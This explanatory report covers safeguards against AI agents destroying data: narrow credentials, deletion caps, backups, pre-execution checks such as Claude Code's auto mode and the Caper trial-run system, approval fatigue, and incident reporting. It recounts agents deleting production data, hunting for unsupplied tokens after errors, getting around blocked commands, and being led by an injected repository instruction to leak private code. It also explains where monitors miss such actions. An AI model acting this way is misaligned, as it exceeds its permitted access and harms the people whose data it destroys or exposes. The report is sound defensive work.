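Separating test and production environments means paying for a second set of infrastructure, and realistic test data is hard to get. Copying production data puts customer records in a less protected place. Invented data may lack the unusual cases that cause bugs. Separation also doesn't protect production from an agent whose job is to change it, like the agents at DataTalks.Club and AWS.

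### Narrow credentials that expire

A narrow credential allows only specified operations on specified resources. An issuing service creates it at the start of a task and sets an expiry time. GitHub, for example, lets an installed app request tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

Expiry protects mainly against forgotten tokens. If Crane's domain token had expired before the PocketOS agent found it, the agent could not have used it. Expiry does almost nothing against a mistake made while a token is still valid, because a deletion can take a single request. A deployer worried about accidents should therefore spend more effort on what a token covers than on how long it lasts.

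The service that receives a request also has to enforce the expiry. Jarmak describes a worker program that has lost its authority to a replacement and then sends a change it prepared earlier. The worker received no notice of the handover, so it is behaving correctly given the information it has. The remedy is to number each handover and have the target reject changes with an old number.

Short-lived credentials require a service to issue them, and that service can fail. They can also interrupt long jobs. For example, a 90-minute database migration may stop partway if its token expires after 60 minutes. Because the identity that issues tokens can grant wide access, the agent must not be able to use it.

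### Separating reading from deleting

Much of an agent's work is reading, and some agents, such as Somarouthu's at Amazon, do little else. These agents can do most of their work with a read-only credential and use a second one for the few tasks that require changes.

Blocking deletion while allowing other changes takes more work, because platforms rarely offer a permission level for it. Amazon's cloud sorts actions into listing, reading, tagging, writing and managing permissions. GitHub's roles run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. Neither separates deletion from other changes, so an administrator has to find each delete operation and deny it by name.

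Even then, an agent may destroy data without deleting anything. A role that can update a customer table can blank every address in it, and a role that can write files can usually overwrite them. The restriction therefore works best on storage that keeps earlier versions.

Agents that cannot delete resources also leave behind test servers and temporary databases, which cost money until they are removed. The agent can instead mark a resource as unwanted, and a scheduled program running under its own identity can remove it a few days later. The program can check the label and the environment first, and a person can review the list.

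### Caps and the speed of deletion

When an agent deletes many items in sequence, the loss depends on how fast it works and how soon someone stops it:

items lost = items deleted per second × seconds until someone stops it

In the September incident, the script removed about 48,000 live files in 103 seconds, or roughly 466 a second. Assuming a steady pace, a person who stopped the script after 20 seconds would have lost about 9,300 files, and even stopping it after 5 seconds would have meant losing more than 2,300.

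A cap on the total number of deletions limits the damage even when no one is watching. If the system halts an agent after 100 deletions, the loss is 100 files, and an agent deleting about 500 files a second would reach that cap in a fifth of a second. A cap on the rate is weaker because the loss keeps growing until someone stops the agent. At 10 deletions a second, an agent stopped after 20 seconds has deleted 200 files, but one left alone for 40 minutes can delete 24,000.

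Choosing the cap is hard. Rebuilding the mirror legitimately required deleting 7,332 old files, so a cap of 100 would have halted the job almost immediately. If the developer had then raised it to 8,000, in the worst case all 8,000 deletions would have hit original files, which is hardly better than relying on a person who takes 20 seconds to react. A safer method is to delete in batches of 100 and check after each batch that the originals are still there, which would take 74 checks for this job.

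A cap must also count deleted items rather than commands. Only one command passed through the harness, but it ran a script that deleted tens of thousands of files. A cap on commands would not have stopped this, so the file system or the service that performs the deletions has to count them. But counting items doesn't help when a single item is very large, as the PocketOS volume was.

A system can estimate the effect of a large single action before allowing it. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network equipment for Microsoft's cloud. Before an agent acts on a device, software works out which services and customers a failure would affect, whether enough spare equipment can cover for the device, and whether other work in progress could make matters worse. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the action and passes it to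 an engineer. Separate limits control how often agents act and how many devices they may affect at once. Estimating the effect requires an accurate map of what depends on what, which a cloud provider is more likely to have than a small software company.

### Delaying permanent deletion

Because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, Nick Davidov was able to recover family photos that Claude Cowork had deleted. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, the agent had used terminal commands, so nothing went to the Trash. The deletion had already synced to iCloud, and there was no Time Machine backup, but Davidov restored tens of thousands of items from iCloud. The account is his own, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes it as an allegation.

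The delay before a deletion becomes permanent should be longer than the deletion might go unnoticed. Railway's 48 hours may not cover a weekend, while 30 days covers most holidays. Even a short delay is more useful if the system alerts a person whenever a large deletion is scheduled. The agent's identity must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the bin, because an agent doing a thorough cleanup could do both.

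The main expense of delaying deletion is storage. A company that deletes 20 GB a day and keeps deleted data for 30 days pays to store 600 GB of unwanted data. Privacy law can also set a deadline for erasing a person's data, in which case the delay has to end before then.

Railway's delay applies only to whole volumes, so it would not help if an agent emptied a database's tables but left the volume in place. Restoring that data would require point-in-time recovery or a backup.

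### Backups out of reach, and the restore

Many backup systems give the production server permission to write backups to storage. If that permission includes overwriting or deleting, an agent on the server can destroy both the database and its backups with the same credential. It is safer to have a separate account read from production and store the copies, and to give production no access to that account. Some storage services can also block deletions by any account until a set date.

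Files that an agent deletes can be recovered if a copy survives where the agent cannot reach it. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to find that the agent had deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the incident to 4 November 2026. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. Dropbox kept the version history where the agent could not alter it. The recovery did not depend on knowing why the agent deleted the files, which remains unclear because, as Cross notes, the model and the interface are undisclosed.

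The other incident is the loss of the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent deleted the edit. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) repeats Aftonbladet's figure of hundreds of days of lost work. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. Without logs, TV4's finding outweighs the anonymous claim, so this should not be counted as an agent incident.

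A person, not an agent, apparently caused the Swedish producers' loss, but the incident is still relevant to recovery. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) quotes TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, who called the failed backup "the big problem". The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. The producers will spend months replacing the work, whereas Baude had the files he lost to an agent back within days. A software team can make the same mistake if it protects its source code but forgets the data that users have added since.

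Only a rehearsal can show that a backup works. In a rehearsal, someone restores the latest copy to an empty machine, starts the application, checks the newest records and writes down how long it took. The time is easy to underestimate, since copying 2 terabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours before anyone can start the database. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while relying on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the recovery path, so the rehearsal should not use the agent's credentials or any that production depends on.

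Rehearsals take an engineer's time and a spare machine, and they copy real customer data to another place that needs protection. With monthly rehearsals, a broken backup goes unnoticed for at most about a month. GitLab had no such routine and discovered that its backups were broken on the night it needed them.

### Which limits would have helped

Thirteen cases have enough published detail to judge what each limit would have done. In the table, "separate environment" means a machine, container or account from which the agent can't reach the originals. "Narrow access" means a credential or path limited to the task's target. The cap stops the agent after it has deleted 100 files, tables or cloud resources. "Did reduce" marks a safeguard that existed and worked. "Blocks task" means that the limit would have prevented the loss but also blocked the job the user wanted. All other entries are estimates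 of what would have happened.

| Case | Separate environment | Narrow access | No right to delete | Cap of 100 | Deletion delay | Separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Prevent | Unclear | Prevent | No effect | Reduce | Did reduce |
| DataTalks.Club | No effect | Prevent | Blocks task | Unclear | Reduce | Did reduce |
| Replit | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | Unclear | Unclear | Did reduce |
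| 87 tables | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | No effect | No effect | Reduce |
| Sol, Lemos | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | Unclear | No effect | Did reduce |
| Sol, Shumer | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce |
| Sol, Kudish | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | Reduce | Reduce | Did reduce |
| Claude Code, `~/` | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce |
| 48,000 files | Prevent | Prevent | Blocks task | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce |
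| Sol, virtual machines | No effect | Prevent | Blocks task | No effect | Reduce | Reduce |
| Kiro | No effect | Prevent | Prevent | No effect | Unclear | Unclear |
| Davidov's photos | No effect | Unclear | Blocks task | Reduce | Did reduce | Reduce |
| Baude's files | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | Unclear | Did reduce | Reduce |

Narrow access seems to do best, since it would have prevented 11 of 13 losses, but this count relies on hindsight. Anyone drawing the boundary after an incident knows which database to exclude, whereas the person setting up the agent has to guess. Separating environments would have prevented nine losses and needs less foresight, because the same rule applies to every task.

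A cap on the number of targets may not prevent an agent from acting on the wrong ones, as happened in the virtual machine case even though the count was right. In the 87-table case, a cap of 100 would never have taken effect.

Removing the agent's permission to delete would have obstructed the work in four cases. DataTalks.Club, for instance, wanted its duplicates deleted. But Baude's task required no deletion, and Lemos only needed to read production data.

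A separate backup limited the loss, or could have, in 12 cases, though it would not have prevented any of the incidents. It also works when the investigator never learns why the agent acted. A team with time for only one of the eight steps this week should probably make a copy that the agent cannot reach and then try to restore it.

### How strong the evidence is

In seven of the 13 cases, a backup or a deletion delay demonstrably saved data. The prevention columns are empty because a blocked deletion is a near miss and rarely becomes public. The cases therefore show which limits were missing, but not how often such limits work elsewhere.

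An agent cannot delete what it has no access to, but it remains uncertain whether the deployer found every other credential the agent could reach, how often an agent looks for them, and how much useful work the restriction prevents.

The closest thing to field data from 2026 is Malik's account of the Microsoft network agents, which combine least privilege, caps, impact estimates and automatic rollback. Malik reports that after several months in production, the agents had resolved more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human intervention. They acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and those actions did not affect customers. Malik also reports no critical incidents and no action that exceeded its predicted blast radius.

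This is encouraging, but Malik is reporting on their own system. The article doesn't give the number of actions, so zero critical incidents could mean a very low rate or a short record. A chart compares the layered controls with a simpler baseline, but the article doesn't explain how the baseline was measured. All the limits were in force together, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. The agents also follow tested playbooks on network devices, which is more predictable than fixing arbitrary code.

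A deployer cannot give an agent broad access and expect it to use only what it needs. Across 544 scenarios in a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have done the job.

A deployer could run the missing comparison itself. It would give an agent the same repair task in a disposable copy of its system, using the usual broad credential in half the runs and a narrow one in the other half. In every run, it would leave a second credential in a nearby file to see whether the agent uses it. If the agent destroyed data outside the task in 30% of the broad runs and 5% of the narrow ones, about 35 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The deployer should also count finished repairs, because a credential can be so narrow that it prevents the repair as well as the damage.

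### Objections to narrow access

Restricting an agent can deprive it of information it needs to act safely. Staging and production at PocketOS may have shared a volume. If they did, an agent with a token limited to staging would have seen a staging volume but not the production service that used it, so deleting the volume would have looked safer than it was.

Restricting an agent's write and delete access while leaving its read access broad helps with accidents, but it also lets an attacker use the agent to leak private data. Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A compromise is to let the agent see the names and labels of resources and the connections between them, but not their contents. In the PocketOS example, a list of the services attached to each volume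 would have been enough.

Permissions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege misses this because reviewers examine each identity separately. For example, a documentation agent may be allowed to edit build instructions that a release agent reads, and the release agent may be allowed to replace production servers. A mistake by the first agent can then reach production through the second. Another agent might have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve someone else's request for it.

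Parisel proposes drawing a map of such influence. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their permissions also span a large enough part of the company. The span depends on a distance between resources:

distance = sensitivity factor × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, and the sensitivity factor runs from 1 to 2. Two ordinary resources that share only the whole company (D = 0) are 1/2 apart, and two in the same department (D = 1) are 1/8 apart. The company chooses the threshold at which an arrow appears. A reviewer then treats each agent as if it also held the permissions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

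This theory has a worked illustration but no measurements. The map shows what a configuration would permit rather than what agents do, and in a company where many agents exchange messages, a low threshold could connect nearly everything. Even without the formula, it is worth identifying who reads what each agent writes.

The most practical objection to narrow credentials is that tasks change midway. An agent that starts by summarising issues may next have to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Narrow credentials block agents more often, and several of the recorded deletions began when an agent worked around an obstacle. If a broader token is in a nearby file, restricting the official one could make the agent more likely to find it. This is another reason to remove stray credentials before narrowing the official ones.

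Parkinson and colleagues propose access that stretches with the task and then shrinks back. The agent always holds a small baseline. It can request more within limits that its owner has set, and each grant is a lease that expires. Holding extra access costs points from a budget that refills over time:

cost per minute = multiplier × sum of the weights of the extra permissions

In the example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The maximum lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so the agent can hold a read permission for up to an hour and a write permission for up to 20 minutes. The multiplier rises as a session combines more of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It is 1.5 with one of them and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. Repeated requests also cost more.

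Suppose an agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and must now fix a build. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points a minute. Adding write access to a public repository opens the outside channel, so the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 points a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for another six and gives them back, it uses 93 points, including a surcharge for the second request. Requesting both at the start for 20 minutes would use 240. The agent gets these figures in advance and can choose the plan that uses fewer points.

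The numbers come from a short simulation that Parkinson and colleagues wrote to illustrate the idea, and they say it is not an empirical result. A model may ignore the prices, or save points by leaving the job unfinished. The scheme also controls only the access that passes through it, so an agent could use a token it finds in a forgotten file without spending any points. Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing agents under four conditions: no information about privilege, a written instruction to prefer less of it, visible prices, and visible prices with an enforced budget. If only the enforced budget changes what agents do, deployers can drop the prices and keep the limit.

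Leases and budgets suit gradual risks better than sudden ones. An agent with delete access for 20 minutes can remove a database in a moment, before it has spent all its points. Parkinson and colleagues accept this. They forbid repository deletion outright in their example and recommend that any power whose misuse cannot be undone be either unavailable or subject to approval for each use.

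## Checking an agent's actions before they run

Some agents need permission to delete because deletion is part of their job. In those cases, a deployer can have the agent's requests checked before they run. The six kinds of check differ mostly in what information the checker receives.

| Check | What it sees | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing; the model reads it before choosing a command | Any command the model does not connect with it | None |
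| Allow and deny rules | The text of the command | What a permitted command does | About 0.01 seconds or less |
| Human approval | Usually the text of the command | Its effects, and more of the text as attention fades | About 8 seconds, if someone is watching |
| Second model | The user's messages and the proposed command | The state of the system | 0.3 to 4 seconds |
| Trial run in an isolated copy | Changes to files in the copy | Effects outside the copy | About 3 seconds, including a model's verdict |
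| Review by a colleague | The proposed code change | Commands the agent runs outside that change | Often hours |

The delays come from two experiments covered below, except the last, which depends on when a colleague is free.

### Written instructions

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 56 of them, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 of these reports, and in 28 the harness had dropped it from the prompt while shortening a long conversation (some reports involve both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow instructions missing from its prompt.

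Soldani (2026) argues in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that people most often lose control of an agent because they confuse instructions with enforced controls, such as permission rules and sandboxes. This is a practitioner's judgement, but the Replit code freeze incident is consistent with it.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block them. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, this model re-reads the conversation at each check, so an instruction can be lost if a summary of the conversation leaves it out. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

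### Allow and deny rules

A rule compares a command with a pattern, then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user. Rules are fast and predictable. Claude Code applies deny rules in every mode, even the one that skips other checks. Deny rules suit operations that no task in a project should need, such as `terraform destroy` in a project that manages production.

Rules are weaker when the same command can have different effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, but what `clean` does depends on a project file called the Makefile. It deletes the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another. A rule based only on the command's text must treat both the same way. Zhong and colleagues found that filters unable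 to detect a command's effects were a factor in 52 of their 290 reports.

Allow rules also tend to accumulate, because each one removes a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python script.

Strict rules can block legitimate work, and users then switch them off. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

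### Human approval and fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, nearly all about harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, says users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the company put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 998 of 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 998. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. The study doesn't settle how much each contributes, so a better test of carelessness is what people do when a dangerous command appears.

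Anthropic ran that test with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own data at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, so engineers may well do better on their own production systems. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

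People performed much better in another experiment, under different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of those seven and spent 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds per prompt. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them should have been refused, so participants had reason to stay alert. Even so, 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet without being asked to.

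In Yan's other two groups, the protection was lost when participants made the final decision. In one group, a model handled the routine actions and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven of the excessive actions, and participants approved 46% of them. The other group wrote standing rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions those rules referred to them. Better detection therefore does little good if the person deciding is inclined to approve.

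*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. It argues that a guard that sends a reviewer hundreds of requests can have a worse outcome than one that sends five, because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time the harmful request arrives. The deployer then has to choose which few requests deserve the reviewer's attention.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little information. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 reports, and 80 reports involved users who had let the agent run without asking for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts state whether an action is recoverable. At PocketOS, a prompt reading "production database, 3 months of bookings,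 cannot be undone" would have been far more useful than `volumeDelete` and an ID.

People also seem to read plans more closely than commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests. Users probably reject some of those plans because of their design rather than any danger. But a plan that includes "delete the old environment and create a new one" lets the user object before the agent starts, and reviewing the plan takes one decision instead of many. The user still needs a separate check on the commands, because the agent may depart from the plan.

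### Claude Code's auto mode

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, an automated reviewer over which the user has little or no control. Auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic's engineering post divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that only read, and commands that match the user's narrower allow rules, run at once.
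2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because version control can usually reverse them.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to a second model, called the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get a bad command approved. Without the explanations and tool output, the classifier often cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", for example, the classifier cannot tell whether a search returned that name or the agent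 made it up.

Anthropic adapted incidents from its own log as examples of what auto mode should block, and some closely resemble public cases. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and searched the machine for other tokens, as the PocketOS agent did. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the closest match by name, much as Sol substituted three other virtual machines.

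Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many excessive actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history.

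In the August study, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total to 943. A person who sees only a few prompts might catch more, but these figures give little support for sending every command to both auto mode and a person.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

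Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Version 2.1.283 extended that default to every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use the settings for US health-privacy law. That change had taken effect by 12 November, when Soldani checked the handbook against version 2.1.322.

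The default blocks have also become more specific and now cover production deployments and migrations, `terraform destroy`, and forced deletion of a folder named by a variable whose value the classifier cannot determine. A recognised attempt to delete the user's home directory skips the classifier by default. In the terminal, the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the harness refuses the command if nobody answers, which is sensible for an unattended session.

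When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In both March and August, Anthropic advised that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Trial runs in an isolated copy

A trial run lets an agent or user see a command's effects instead of guessing them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees what changed and can undo it. On 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes before they reached the real files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about as often as usual, and users had fewer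 prompts to answer.

YoloFS relies on the agent to judge its own command, or on the user to find the damage at the end. Wu and colleagues give that judgement to a separate model, in a system called Caper:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
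3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, while the median raw record is 62.5.
4. A second model reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

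In one test case, the user asks the agent to run a routine database migration with `make migrate`. The command looks harmless, but in this project it drops three tables as well as running the requested migration. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. In Caper's trial run, the database file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because data appeared to have been lost and there was no backup. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database and ran only the script, which completed the migration with the tables intact. The approver detected the damage because it changed the file's size, so a migration that overwrote every customer's address with text of the same length might have passed.

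To measure detection, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a project's own script or program damages a file that the user never mentioned. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe versions. Without the report of effects, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe versions, because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous tasks and often refused both.

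The gain was smaller on SABER, an existing set of 682 command-line tasks that covers leaks and weakened security as well as deletion. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, in 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems, and in 19.7% with no check. On tasks about destroying data, however, Caper did no better than auto mode. Harm occurred in 14.3% of those tasks with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task. Agents also completed a smaller share of SABER tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than with no check (57.4%), partly because they more often declined or stopped to ask.

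Several features of the tests favour Caper or limit the comparison. Wu and colleagues designed the 102 paired tasks themselves, ran each task once, and replaced auto mode's usual classifier with the model Caper used. Only 174 of the SABER tasks concern an agent's own mistakes on a reasonable request. The paired tasks still strongly support the basic idea, because the approver's judgement improved greatly when it could see what the command had done.

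Caper's median delay was 3.2 seconds, and 95% of decisions took no more than 6.4 seconds. The same model took 3.3 seconds without the report, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the model's decision. The container work added about half a second to each allowed command.

The method covers only the effects of shell commands inside the container. It would not have shown what the PocketOS request was about to delete, because that deletion happened on Railway's servers. For cloud resources, the nearest equivalent is a preview such as Terraform's `plan`. A trial also shows only one run, and the command may behave differently on another day or with another configuration.

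### How a small error rate adds up

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands, two of which are dangerous. A checker misses 15% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, roughly the rates Caper achieved on the paired tasks. On average:

- dangerous commands caught: 2 × 0.85 = 1.7
- false alarms: 998 × 0.01, or about 10.

Only about one block in seven is justified, so a person reviewing blocks will get used to false alarms. If that person approves 46% of the dangerous requests, as Yan's participants did, the number of those requests stopped falls from 1.7 to about 0.9. It may be safer to make the agent find another route than to let the person override the block.

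If the two errors are independent, there is a 28% chance that at least one dangerous command gets through. If 20 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, about three of those 20 would run, and access limits and separate backups would have to contain the damage.

The checker still saves people a lot of time. Someone who spends 8 seconds on each prompt would need more than two hours to review 1,000 of them, but only about a minute and a half to review the dozen or so commands the checker blocks. If every command takes 3.2 seconds to check, the agent waits about 53 minutes in total. Auto mode removes much of that wait by letting harmless reads and ordinary file edits skip the check.

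### Review by a colleague

A colleague who reviews a code change can notice things the other checks miss, such as a migration that drops a column another team still uses. But the reviewer usually sees a comparison of the old and new text and perhaps some test results. Jarmak warns that such a record may not show whether the tests covered the relevant behaviour, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. For a database change, the author should therefore attach the results of a trial run on a copy of the database, including row counts before and after.

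Review protects production only if a rejection stops the change. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate, which does this, from an advisory review, which can record a rejection but can't stop the change. A comment saying "do not merge" is advisory if the agent has permission to merge. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, and from approving its own. The repository's settings should enforce the same rule, so that enforcement doesn't depend on a classifier.

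Commands that an agent runs directly on a live system don't go through code review. This is one reason to define infrastructure in files and change it through pull requests, where a colleague can see that a change would delete an environment and question it. Reviews such as the two that Amazon required for changes to critical systems take engineers' time, and agents increase the number of changes to review. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets less attention, and approval fatigue occurs in code review instead of at the terminal.

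### Which actions merit which check

Jarmak's principle is to check for each kind of problem with the simplest mechanism that can detect it. For coding agents, the main considerations are whether an action is reversible and how many people it affects.

- Reading files and editing code under version control can go ahead without approval, provided that the agent cannot alter the saved history.
- Operations that no task needs, such as deleting a production volume, belong in a deny rule as well as outside the agent's permissions.
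- Builds, scripts and cleanup commands that affect only local files merit a trial run. A second model that reads the command is the fallback where a trial is impractical.
- Changes to shared test systems merit a second model, because a mistake there costs other people time but rarely destroys anything permanently.
- Code and infrastructure changes bound for production merit review by a colleague, with the merge locked until that person approves.
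- Production migrations and permanent deletions merit a trial on a copy or a preview, followed by approval from a person who sees the exact targets and whether a tested backup exists. If nobody answers, the system should refuse.

The group of actions that need human approval has to stay small, or its prompts will become as routine as the rest. An organisation can relax checks for one class of action at a time, based on the record for that class. A hundred correct deletions of test servers, for example, do not justify removing the approval step for production databases.

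## Reporting an incident: what to write, whom to tell and when

An organisation needs a record of its agents' failures, including those it repaired before any customer noticed, to judge which checks to relax. Google's postmortem triggers, such as data loss of any kind, already cover most deletions, but not cases where an agent did something alarming and nothing broke.

### Triggers

A trigger for reporting should be something an engineer can see within minutes. "Agent error" is a poor trigger because the cause may take weeks to establish and may stay disputed, as it did at Amazon. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object on similar grounds to AI laws whose conditions nobody can judge without an investigation. A report is meant to produce the findings of an investigation, so the duty to report should not depend on already having them.

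A deployer could require a written report whenever:

- an agent deletes, overwrites or exposes data outside its task, even if someone restores it
- an agent's action interrupts a service that people depend on
- an agent uses a credential that nobody supplied for the task
- an agent gets around a refusal, for example by writing a script after the harness blocks a command
- someone relied on an agent's false statement about a test, a backup or a deletion
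- an engineer or a customer asks for one.

Near misses need a narrower rule. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which could include every forgotten token on a laptop. Automated checks also block harmless commands every day, and nobody would keep reporting those.

The harness can count blocked commands, so people need to write up a near miss only when a blocked command would have destroyed or leaked production data, or when luck prevented the damage. Bruno Lemos, for example, was lucky to have an hour-old manual backup. A team that files such an event under "no data lost" may not have a backup next time.

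### Records to save first

Evidence can disappear quickly after an incident. The harness updates itself, a developer tidies the settings, and the vendor's logs expire. A deployer should therefore do the following before anyone starts on the causes:

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials, but keep the container or virtual machine it ran in.
2. Copy the session file, and those of any subagents, before asking the agent anything.
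3. Save the permission settings, allow rules and project instruction files as they stood.
4. Write down the versions of the harness and each connected tool, and every model named in the session file, since a harness may switch models partway through.
5. Download the hosting company's request log and the database's own log.
6. Ask the agent's vendor in writing to keep its copy of the session.

The last request is urgent because providers may not keep inputs and outputs for long. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing, and a deployer with such an agreement has only its own logs.

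Someone should also compute a hash of the session file and send the hash to a person outside the team. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the file changes, so in a dispute the deployer can use it to show that nobody has edited the file since the hash was sent.

Repairs can destroy evidence too. Under the EU's AI Act, a company investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team whose database has been wiped can follow the same principle by restoring the backup to a new volume and keeping the damaged one, which takes some extra storage and very little time.

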